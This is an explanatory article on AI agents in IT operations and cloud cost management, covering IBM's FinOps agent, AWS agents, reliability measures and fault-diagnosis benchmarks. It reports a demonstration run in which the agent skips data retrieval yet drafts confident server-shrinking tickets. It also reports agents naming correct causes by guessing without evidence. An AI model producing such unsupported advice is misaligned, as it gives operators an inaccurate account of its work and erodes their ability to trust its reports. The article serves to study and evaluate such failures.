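# Reliability and assurance of AI agents in IT operations and cloud cost management

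## What agents do in IT operations and cloud cost management

Many companies now rent the processors, storage and network capacity that their software runs on from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, and pay by the hour or by the amount they use. An engineer can start a hundred servers in a few minutes without asking for budget approval, and the company is billed later. A site reliability engineering (SRE) team keeps running software within agreed levels of availability and speed. A FinOps (finance and operations) team works with engineers, accountants and business managers on the cost and value of cloud services.

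IT operations and cloud cost management teams have begun to hand parts of their work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. With the right permissions, an agent can fetch a cloud bill, trace a charge to a particular server, open a ticket about it and, in some set-ups, shut the server down, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only comment on a bill that someone pastes into it.

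### The work and the data behind it

Suppose the checkout page of a web shop slows down one morning. An alert goes off, and a site reliability engineer (SRE) opens the telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. It includes metrics (numbers over time, such as processor load), logs (dated lines about single events) and traces (the path of one customer's request through the programs that handle it). She finds that a software release from the night before has filled the memory, so she restores the previous version and records the incident in a ticket.

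The same company's FinOps team starts from the bill. *FinOps Agent* (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM Research, divides the team's work into three repeating phases: Inform (find out who spends what), Optimize (pay a lower rate or use less) and Operate (keep improving). Each provider uses its own billing terms, so much of the work is making figures comparable before anyone can make decisions. A common billing format called FOCUS should make this easier. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), about 68% of respondents with more than $100 million of spending already use the format or experiment with it. Organisations of that size have on average 8 to 10 FinOps practitioners and 3 to 10 contractors, which means at least $5 million of spending per person. This probably explains a good part of the appeal of agents.

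Both teams also read tickets and change logs. Tickets are records in programs such as Jira and ServiceNow of who should do what. Change logs show who altered which machine and when.

Cutting costs can hurt performance because servers need spare capacity for peak demand. Suppose the web shop rents a server with eight processors. On an average afternoon only two are busy, so a cost report shows the server as three-quarters idle, but on Friday evenings demand rises to six. A server with four processors would cost about half as much but couldn't handle Friday evenings, when the shop earns most of its money. Conversely, a site reliability engineer (SRE) who adds servers to be safe raises the bill. A sudden rise in the bill may also be the first sign of a technical fault, such as a program that repeats a failed request thousands of times an hour. Neither the cost team nor the SRE team can therefore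 judge a change from its own data alone.

In cloud cost management, *rightsizing* means changing a cloud resource to a size that fits its measured use, such as from eight processors to four. The term applies even if the change is unwise. A *commitment* is a promise to pay for a set amount of cloud use over a fixed term in return for a discount. A company that commits to ten servers for a year at 30% off still pays for all ten in a month when it runs six. AWS sells commitments as Savings Plans and Reserved Instances.

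*Anomaly detection* compares spending with its usual pattern and raises an alert when spending departs from it, such as when a database that usually costs $200 a day costs $900. An alert does not prove that anything is wrong, because the increase may come from growth in a new workload, as AWS notes on its product page. *Cost allocation* assigns each part of the bill to the team or product that caused it. For example, if three teams share a database that costs $9,000 a month, the company can charge each team in proportion to the queries it runs.

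### IBM's FinOps agent, step by step

Vo and colleagues built a system that shows how these pieces work together. A user in a FinOps role asks for help with the pending cost and resource recommendations, to fit a new product launch into the existing budget. No single query can answer this, because the money might come from underused machines, spending that has risen for no business reason, or commitments that the company pays for but does not fully use. Each possibility raises further questions. An oversized database, for instance, requires checking its workload over time and how a smaller machine would affect its speed.

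Three agents share the job: a planning agent turns the request into a sequence of steps and tracks progress, a data retrieval agent fetches what each step needs, and an analysis agent combines the results and writes recommendations. All three use the ReAct (reasoning and acting) pattern, in which the model writes down what it intends to do, calls a tool, reads the result and then reasons again. If the tool returns an error, the model can correct its call and try again.

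The retrieval agent has six tools that draw on two IBM products, Turbonomic and Apptio. Turbonomic monitors how applications use their machines, and Apptio handles the finances.

| Tool | Data from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_applications_names` | Turbonomic | The business applications the company runs |
| `get_entities` | Turbonomic | The servers, containers and storage behind one application |
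| `get_actions` | Turbonomic | Proposed changes of size, placement or scale |
| `get_spending_anomaly_events` | Apptio | Unusual spending |
| `get_commitment_recommendations` | Apptio | Current commitments and suggested purchases |
| `get_rightsizing_recommendations` | Apptio | Measured use, suggested size and estimated saving |

Three of the six tools return finished recommendations, and two of those include a savings estimate. Older, conventional software, rather than the language model, works out from raw telemetry that a server is too large. The agent gathers the recommendations, weighs them against the user's request and passes them to the right people. Any error in a savings estimate therefore arises before the agent does anything, and a better language model would not remove it.

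Turbonomic and Apptio use different identifiers and different terms, so an "application" in Turbonomic is a "service" in Apptio. The IBM team put a single data model over both products, which is queried in GraphQL, a language that lets the client specify exactly which fields it wants. Small translation routines map each field to its source. The agent turns a plain request ("list cost anomalies for applications with rightsizing actions pending") into a GraphQL query. Before running the query, the system checks that the fields exist, but this check can't detect a well-formed query that doesn't match the request.

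The agent's last step is to create a ticket in ServiceNow. Under the plan it drew up with the language model GPT-4o, the agent should first investigate what caused each recommendation and whether it is necessary. It files a record for audit if the FinOps team can make the change alone, or assigns the record to the SRE team if the change needs SRE oversight.

The paper also includes what it presents as a complete run, which departs from this plan. The agent lists four applications and then looks up the machines behind each one. The published data model requires the application's name for that lookup, but the agent's queries omit it and return the same list of twenty machines for one application after another. The agent then stops retrieving data, without requesting proposed actions, anomalies, commitments or rightsizing data. In its closing message, it states that it would first need to obtain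 the recommended actions, but it lists actions anyway. Under each of the four applications, it drafts the same ticket to move one particular server to a smaller size.

The paper's screenshots show nothing to support the advice to shrink the server, although they may omit steps and the system is a prototype. The tickets look as orderly as they would if the advice were supported. Vo and colleagues tested the design on mock data with five language models, all since superseded, and the results varied widely between models.

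### Answers, recommendations and executed changes

Agents that "optimise" cloud spending may answer questions, recommend changes or make changes themselves, and this difference matters more than the choice of model.

An answer describes how things are, for example that storage costs rose by 12% last month, mostly in one account. Anyone can check it against the bill. A recommendation proposes an action and usually predicts its effect, for example that moving a server to a smaller size will save $140 a month. Checking it requires knowing how the server behaves under load, who depends on it and whether an existing discount already covers it, and part of the prediction can't be verified until later. When an agent executes the change itself, it calls the provider's interface and the server restarts at the new size. If the agent misjudged the load on Friday evening, customers notice the problem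 before the FinOps team does.

Filing a ticket normally counts as making a recommendation, because a person still has to act on the ticket before any system changes. How much that person's review adds depends on what the ticket contains and how many other tickets they have to handle. A company can also connect its ticketing system to software that carries out certain tickets automatically, in which case the agent that files the ticket has in effect made the change. The agent's permissions alone do not show this, so an assessment also has to trace what happens after the ticket is filed.

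### What the cloud companies offer in late 2026

AWS documents its cost agent in the most detail. AWS (2026) announced a preview of AWS FinOps Agent on 9 June. According to the user guide (AWS, 2026), the agent answers questions about spending, investigates anomalies, collects savings recommendations and writes reports, either on request, on a schedule or when an anomaly alert arrives. When it investigates an anomaly, it works out whether the customer used more, paid a higher rate or both. If the customer grants access to CloudTrail, the AWS log of who changed what, the agent also searches for a change around the time costs rose. Without that access, it can describe the increase but can't search the log for a cause.

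The guide lists three actions the agent can take in outside systems. It can create a Jira ticket, comment on one, and post a message in Slack. It can also set up a rule in the customer's account that listens for anomaly alerts. The list does not include resizing a server, deleting a disk or buying a commitment. So the output of AWS's agent is answers and recommendations. The recommendations come from two existing AWS services, Cost Optimization Hub and Compute Optimizer, and the guide states that the agent "does not generate its own optimization analysis". IBM's prototype has the same division of labour.

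AWS has gone further with agents in operations than in cost management. It made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March and describes it as a teammate that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents" in AWS, in other clouds and in customers' own data centres (AWS, 2026). AWS introduced a successor, the AWS Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference later in the year. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, the new agent can review changes before they reach production and help investigate and resolve problems, but its financial functions remain in preview.

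AWS introduced another product, the Well-Architected Agent, in October. Ghoshal (2026), in *AWS seeks to automate cloud optimization with new AI agent*, reports AWS's claim that the agent speeds up cloud optimisation and analysts' warning that its performance will depend on context. The user guide for the FinOps Agent gives some support to that warning. AWS invites customers to upload files that specify which team owns which account, or that instruct the agent to ignore rightsizing in production accounts. Without such a file, the agent cannot identify a little-used server as the company's emergency reserve.

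Less public information is available about Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft. *FinOps X 2026 Day 2 Keynote* (Nhem, 2026) reports that Google Cloud and IBM both presented new features in June at FinOps X, the FinOps Foundation's trade conference. IBM's came from Cloudability, its cloud cost product. One session, FinOps Foundation's *Building Autonomous FinOps Agents for Cost Optimization*, was advertised as a live build of an agent on Google's Gemini Enterprise that finds waste in Google Cloud and "initiates the cleanup process". It is unclear from the abstract whether this means opening a ticket or deleting resources, and a conference demonstration is weaker evidence than product documentation. Microsoft offers a monitoring tool, Microsoft Cost Management, which Vo and colleagues list alongside rivals from AWS, Google and Oracle, and it supplies billing data in the FOCUS format, but neither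 fact establishes what a Microsoft agent can do with a customer's bill.

The benefits that sellers advertise deserve the same caution. AWS claims that its FinOps Agent helps customers resolve cost anomalies faster. In *Introducing AI-Powered Cost Investigations For Cost Anomalies*, AWS promises a plain-language analysis of the cause "in minutes". Speed is easy to observe, but it is not evidence that the analysis is correct. The monthly savings listed with each recommendation are estimated before the change is made, so adding them up gives a forecast rather than the actual savings.

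### What practitioners report

The *State of FinOps* survey is the main source on adoption. Its 2026 edition has 1,192 respondents, whose companies together spend more than $83 billion a year on cloud services. Only a fifth of respondents work at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to slides from the FinOps Foundation (2026), so the results mostly describe large companies.

The most frequently quoted figure is that 98% of respondents manage AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 (CIO Dive) and 31% in 2024 (Vo and colleagues). These teams track what their companies pay for models and the machines that run them, but they do not necessarily use AI to do FinOps work. FinOps Foundation's *AI for FinOps* gives a more relevant figure: 81% of practitioners in the same survey call AI an important productivity tool in their practice. That could include someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet.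 None of these figures gives the share of companies in which an agent changes anything.

In *AI for FinOps*, Morley (2026) collected accounts from interviews with advanced practitioners for the FinOps Foundation. At a Danish media company, an AI system compares budget spreadsheets with the latest estimates and produces a new one for the finance department. Other teams have agents that examine an underused resource, find its owner and assign a Jira ticket. One team reports that the first investigation of each ticket fell from 15 minutes to almost nothing. Some teams use agents to check proposed infrastructure changes against cost rules before deployment. A North American technology company uses access logs to find the last person who logged in to an account and messages them about the account's cost; 40% to almost 50% of the messages lead to action.

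These accounts come from enthusiasts, and the numbers measure effort and response. An action rate of 40% shows that people clicked, resized or deleted, but not how much the bill fell or how often someone had to restore what they had removed. In all of these accounts, the work is now mostly finding waste and showing it to the right person. The FinOps Foundation's list of early uses also includes the automated purchase of discounts, where software commits money, but there is no count of the companies that do this.

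Morley found a "trust gap" when agents move from recommending changes to making them. Most organisations are not yet comfortable letting an agent alter production systems or delete resources without human approval. Practitioners told him that models still make enough mistakes that someone has to verify their work.

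## What reliability means for an agent that repeats a task

A cost management agent does the same job many times. It might read the cloud bill every Monday, look for oversized servers and file tickets. A company that depends on it needs to know how often it will do the job correctly, and one good demonstration can't show that.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known mix of tasks and known operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents lack all three. An agent with web access may encounter pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

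Reliability is easier to define for a cost agent. The web shop from the earlier example could define a failure as a suggested server size that can't handle Friday evening's load. It could use its own 200 servers as the mix of tasks and a month with complete usage data as the operating conditions. Without a statement like this, "95% reliable" has no definite meaning.

### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and calibration

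Average accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. Two agents with the same average can still differ in several ways that matter to their users.

*Consistency* means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)² and average this value over all tasks. The score is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore scores 1, so the score is only useful alongside the average success rate.

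Agents can also vary in how they carry out a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers 19 tasks such as email search and scheduling, found that repeated runs typically called the same tools in the same order but with different values. A cost agent that varied in this way might fetch two weeks of processor load data in one run and two months in the next, and then suggest different server sizes.

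*Robustness* means that performance holds up under changes that shouldn't matter. For example, "Which servers can we shrink?" and "List our oversized machines" should produce the same list. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. They compute the same ratio for tool failures and changes in data format.

*Calibration* means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, if a calibrated agent makes 50 recommendations with 80% confidence, about 40 turn out to be right. An agent that states 80% confidence in every recommendation and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the 20% that are wrong. That requires *discrimination*, which means that the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

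Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models recovered well from tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the request was worded differently. Calibration clearly improved, while discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

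One objection is that measuring consistency and calibration will become redundant once models are good enough, since a model that never fails is also consistent and easy to calibrate. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited because neither benchmark involves servers or cloud bills, they tried only one agent set-up on each, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

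They also measure safety, meaning how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. They keep it out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. For systems that act on their surroundings, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures describe success over repeated runs:

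- **pass@1** is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. It is the same as average accuracy.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is practically 100%, but pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the agent is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight runs.

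Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the same quality every time. A programmer can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but a company can't let an agent resize a production server eight times and keep the best result. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, adopts pass^k for this reason, but its default is k = 1, which makes the measure the same as the average success rate.

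*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a way to estimate it. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. This estimate is then averaged over all tasks. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

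These estimates are valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If the first run shrinks a server, the second starts from a smaller server and is a different task. A tester therefore has to restore the system between runs or work on a copy.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail customer-service tasks, but solved only about 25% of the tasks in all eight runs (pass^8). Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8) if every task had been equally hard for the agent, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. The actual figure is in between, so the agent solved some tasks reliably and others only on some runs.

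Benchmarks often still lead with pass@1, an agent's average success rate on a single run. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 faults in running software, with three trials at each reasoning setting, and ranked them by pass@1. The best configuration reached 64.3%. That average alone doesn't show whether an agent that repaired a fault once would repair it again.

### Random failures and fixed failures

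Suppose two agents review servers for possible savings. Agent A fails in a random tenth of its runs, whatever the server. Agent B always fails on the same tenth of servers and always succeeds on the rest.

| Measure | Agent A: random failures | Agent B: fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0.64 | 1.00 |

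If the company notices that all of agent B's failures involve database servers, it can give those servers to an engineer and rely on the agent for everything else. It can't do this with agent A, which could fail on any server next time.

Agent B is safer only once someone has found the pattern in its errors. Until then it may recommend shrinking the same database every month, and a reviewer who sees the same advice five times may start to believe it. The pattern also has to be detectable before the agent acts, either from a feature of the case or from the agent's confidence. A new model or a change in the data can change which cases the agent gets wrong, so the company has to check the pattern again after each update.

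The company can make agent A more reliable by running it three times and following the majority answer. This raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%, provided that the runs fail independently and each answer is simply right or wrong. The method works when the agent only gives advice, because extra runs don't change any systems. It doesn't help with agent B, which would make the same mistake in all three runs.

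Real agents are usually a mixture of the two. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation between runs of less than one point on a scale of 100. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

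An expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to financial work. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, so someone who had seen only its best run would have thought it nearly ready for use. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, so any one of them would have shown that it should not handle this task.

The consistency of newer models can also differ from one kind of task to another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. On another group, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass@3 and pass^3, so, like agent B, it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

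An agent may also fail the same case every time because the test is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Before a company stops giving an agent a certain group of cases, someone should check that the agent's answers to them really are wrong.

### How IBM tested its FinOps agent

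Vo and colleagues gave their agent only the product launch request and ran it on the mock data ten times with each of the five language models. Two FinOps experts helped define the correct plan.

| Model | Planning | Plan execution | Retrievals that worked | "Recommendation accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 59% | 100% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 100% | 37% | 28% | 60% |
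| Mistral Large | 60% | 51% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 405B | 35% | 22% | 16% | 60% |

Newer models might well score higher, but a rerun with the same measures would have the same problems.

The most serious problem is in the last column, recommendation accuracy, which Vo and colleagues define as the percentage of runs that "produced valid ServiceNow optimization records". A ticket can be valid in this sense and still advise the company to shrink a server that it needs. Anthropic's guide separates what an agent claims to have done from the final state of the system, so a flight-booking agent succeeds only if the reservation exists. By that standard, IBM's agent succeeded at creating tickets, but judging whether their advice was sound would require checking the servers and the bill, which this measure doesn't cover.

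The retrieval column shows that a run can count as accurate even when retrievals fail. With GPT-4o mini, about four in ten retrievals failed, yet all ten runs counted as accurate. Assuming six retrievals per run, at least five of those runs lacked some of the data the plan called for. With Llama 405B, only 16% of retrievals worked, but 60% of runs still ended in a valid record. The published demonstration, in which the agent drafted tickets without fetching any proposed actions, would presumably count as accurate too.

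Some of the numbers also don't fit their definitions. Vo and colleagues describe plan execution accuracy as the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent carried out the plan correctly, so every score should be a multiple of 10%. None of the five scores in that column is, and neither is Llama's 35% for planning. The team may have averaged the share of steps that succeeded in each run. If so, the 76% score measures how much of the plan the agent completed on average, and the number of fully correct runs remains unknown. That number could be zero, if each run completed only about three-quarters of the plan.

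The text also credits GPT-4o with slightly better plan execution than GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o scored 76% and GPT-4o mini 78%. The difference is too small to show that either model is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of a 500-task coding benchmark, whereas IBM had ten runs of one task.

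The team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. That reduces variation but doesn't remove it, because small differences in how the provider's computers process a request can change the output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 agent runs, reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points and that the variation persisted at temperature zero.

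Ten runs of the same request could have given a useful measure of consistency, but the paper doesn't report results for individual runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the test doesn't show how rewording the request would affect the agent. It also doesn't measure the agent's confidence. The test covers only one use case, so it can't show which kinds of request the agent would always get wrong.

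### What ten successes in ten runs establish

GPT-4o's 100% for recommendations comes from ten runs, and a perfect score in such a short test is weak evidence that an agent is nearly perfect. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all ten runs about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

If an agent's true success rate is r, the chance of ten successes in a row is r^10. That chance is about 5% at r = 74% and smaller at any lower rate. Ten successes in ten runs therefore support the claim that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time, at 95% confidence, but they don't support a higher minimum at that confidence level.

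*CORE-RL* (2026), a work on testing automated control systems, gives the general formula. After N runs without failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 26%. If some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which works for any number of successes and is explained in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). For nine successes in ten runs, the lower limit on the success rate is about 61%, 13 points below the limit for ten successes in ten runs.

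The difference between a 74% and a 100% success rate grows when the agent repeats the job. IBM's perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 74% per run. An agent with that rate, run weekly, would have about a 9% chance of completing two months (eight runs) without a failure.

The 74% lower bound assumes that the runs are independent and a fair sample of the work ahead, and both assumptions favour the agent. IBM's ten runs all used the same request and the same mock data, so the bound can't be applied to another company's bill, or even to a different question about the same bill. More repetitions would narrow the range for this case, but evidence about other cases requires testing other requests and data. The number of trials a deployment needs depends on the failure rate the company can accept. Because the score counts valid records, the bound applies to how reliably the agent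 creates tickets, not to how often its advice is sound.

### The claim of parity with a practitioner

Vo and colleagues conclude that the agent achieved "comparable performance as same as a real FinOps practitioner" with some of the better models. No practitioner took the test, so there is no human score to compare with.

The closest thing to a human standard is the plan that the two experts helped define. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, matched it in all ten runs, which shows that the agent could list the right steps in the right order for this request. But practitioners also have to carry out the steps and judge what they find. The best execution score was 78%, and nobody knows what a person would have scored. The human score may be lower than one would expect, because people also skip steps and misread bills.

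To test the claim, researchers would have to give practitioners and the agent the same unfamiliar cases with the same data. Reviewers who don't know who gave which advice would then judge whether it was sound, ideally by checking it against later usage figures.

Such comparisons exist for database repair. Fu and colleagues cite results from DBA-Bench, a benchmark that uses live PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, and the best automated baseline repaired 17.9%. Repairing a database is a different job from reviewing a cloud bill, and newer agents may have narrowed the gap. Still, the gap in this related field is large, and IBM's test does not rule out a similar one in cost management.

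## Diagnosis: naming the right cause and having the evidence for it

Researchers can test fault diagnosis more easily than cost advice because they can break a system on purpose and compare the agent's answer with the known cause. This is probably one reason there is far more evidence on diagnosing faults than on judging savings. An agent can still name the right cause by luck, and several teams have started to check what it looked at before it answered.

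### Correct and grounded diagnoses

The root cause of a failure is the earliest condition in its causal chain that an operator could have acted on. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and illustrates it with an incident at a payment service. A new release stores data in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, and the service keeps pausing to free some of it. Payments slow down, so the checkout program repeats its requests, and the extra traffic makes everything slower until an alert goes off. The alert is a symptom of the root cause, which is the way the release was configured.

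Suppose an agent investigating this incident sees that the payment service is slow and receiving unusually heavy traffic, and reports that a surge in demand has overloaded it. A test that checks only whether the agent named the right service would count this as correct. The explanation is wrong, because the extra traffic consists of repeated requests and began after the slowdown. If the company adds servers in response, the bill rises and the new servers fill their memory too. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking whether memory or traffic rose first, and by looking for a recent release in the change log.

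A diagnosis is *correct* if it names the component that failed and what went wrong in it. It is *grounded* if the agent has also collected observations that connect the symptom to that cause and rule out the plausible alternatives. A diagnosis can be correct without being grounded, and an agent can collect all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Many older tests can't tell whether an agent that named the right cause had evidence for it. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) notes that a label for the final cause doesn't separate evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck", so it describes 400 faults from a 2025 competition that also come with a score for the evidence. Some tests compare the wording of the agent's explanation with a reference text, which can hide a partly wrong diagnosis, according to *Stalled,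 Biased, and Confused* (2026). For example, the partly wrong diagnosis "The payment service ran out of capacity because of heavy traffic" shares many words with the true account.

### ITBench and ITBench-AA

IBM's ITBench, from 2025, was an early attempt to test agents on realistic IT work. Its SRE scenarios involve outages in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of servers. Others cover security and cloud costs. Early agents did poorly on it. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives a success rate of 14% as an example of an ITBench result.

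*ITBench-AA* (2026), by IBM and the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is a newer version with 59 SRE tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that models can't have seen them in training. In each task, the agent receives files recorded during an incident, including alerts, logs, traces and a map of the application. It searches them with shell commands and submits a list of the Kubernetes components that caused the failure. In one public task, customers can't reach a shop's front end. The alerts give the time of the incident, the traces and logs narrow the problem to front-end traffic, and the configuration files contain the correct answer, a network rule that blocks that traffic.

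An agent scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of the true causes. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of the causes it listed that are correct. For example, if two components caused an incident, an agent that names only those two scores 100%, one that also names two other components scores 50%, and one that names only one of the two causes scores 0%. The published figure is an average over all tasks, with three attempts at each.

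When the ITBench-AA benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The top score rose about nine points in six months.

The 56% is an average score, not the share of incidents that the agent diagnosed correctly. If every incident had a single cause, an agent that always named it along with one component that wasn't at fault would score 50%. So would an agent that was exactly right half the time and completely wrong otherwise. An engineer would much prefer the first agent, because checking two components is quick. The average doesn't show which of the two a company would get.

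A different measure can also make agents look much better. Sebin and colleagues scored their ITBench runs by recall, the share of true causes that appear anywhere on the agent's list, and Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.5%. They chose recall because the models listed at most three to five candidates and because engineers prefer it. Recall is a sensible measure if a person reviews the list, but it would be a poor one for an agent that restarts everything on it.

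### Why longer investigations did not score better

At the launch of ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute the lower score despite more turns to the scoring rule. Each component wrongly listed as a cause lowers the score, even when the true cause is also listed. Agents that keep investigating tend to list more components, such as other parts of the system that showed symptoms at the same time.

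Some of the extra entries are more reasonable than the score suggests. The testers cause certain faults with a program that deliberately disrupts the system, and a persistent agent may find that program and name it. This counts as an error against the official answer, but an operator could have switched the program off, so there is a good case that it is the root cause by the definition above. This problem would rarely arise in an ordinary outage, where nobody is injecting faults, whereas blaming a component that only shows symptoms would mislead an engineer in any outage.

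Difficulty probably explains part of the pattern as well. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 diagnosis runs by nine agent designs on a simulated train-booking system. Among agents that investigate step by step, failed runs took up to 11.4 more rounds on average than successful runs by the same agent. An agent that hasn't found a convincing cause keeps looking, so hard incidents lead to longer runs. Cutting those runs short would save money, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the diagnoses.

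### Correct answers with incomplete evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of grounding. The researchers created 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration systems: OnlineBoutique, a shop made of 11 small programs, and TrainTicket, a booking system made of 41. For each fault, they confirmed that the system had failed in the intended way and then recorded what every diagnostic tool returned. An agent can choose its own tools and targets, but all agents investigating the same fault work from the same recorded results.

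The team also listed the facts that would establish each cause, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. An agent's evidence is complete if it covers one full route. In one set of faults, for example, a label is wrong. A Kubernetes service finds the programs that do its work by searching for a label, so if the label is wrong, it finds nothing. To establish this fault, an agent has to see that the service has no programs behind it. It also has to see the label that the service searches for and the label that the programs carry, either in two separate checks or in one configuration file. Two experienced reviewers checked each set of requirements, and the team revised 9.4% of them.

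GPT-5, a 2025 model that has since had several successors, named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. Almost half of these correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique (33.1% of all cases) and 43% on TrainTicket (29.4% of all cases) lacked at least one fact needed to establish the cause.

Three of the published investigations show what was missing. All three ended in the correct diagnosis.

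| Fault | What the agent saw | What it never checked |
|---|---|---|
| The shipping service searches for the label `shipping_service`, but its program carries `shippingservice` | The service searched for the first label and found no programs | The label on the program |
| The login service contacts the database on port 34001, but the database uses port 3306 | Connections to port 34001 failed | Which port the database uses |
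| The product catalogue's code contains a three-second pause | Response times rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, with no relevant errors in the logs | The code |

The test makes such guesses easier because the agent must choose from a list of permitted components and fault types, which an engineer in a real outage does not have. If responses suddenly take four seconds and the logs contain no errors, "artificial delay in the code" is an attractive choice.

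Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models to check whether the agents had found valid evidence that the researchers' requirements left out. In only 5% had the agent established the cause that way. In 73%, it had stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing it to the faulty setting or resource. In the remaining 22%, it had guessed while other explanations were still possible.

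Their results also show that extra steps are useful if they test something new, and that the software around the model has a large influence on whether they do. Qwen3-8B, a small model, took about 16 steps per case on OnlineBoutique, but 45% of its tool calls exactly repeated earlier ones, and it gathered complete evidence in only 19% of cases. GPT-5 took fewer than six steps, with almost no repetition, and often stopped too soon. The researchers then ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in a basic reasoning loop and in Codex, a program designed for coding agents. With Codex, the average number of steps rose from 7.4 to 11.9, the share of cases with complete evidence from 68% to 83%, and the share diagnosed correctly from 81% to 86%.

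Other benchmarks have found a similar gap. Lu and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76.0% of agents (presumably of agent runs) identified a correct root-cause service but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the cause to the symptom. In their own test, Lu and colleagues asked agents to map which services had affected which others. They scored each map by doubling the number of links it shared with the true map and dividing by the total number of links in both, so a perfect map scores 1. Even when agents named the right service, no design averaged more than 0.67.

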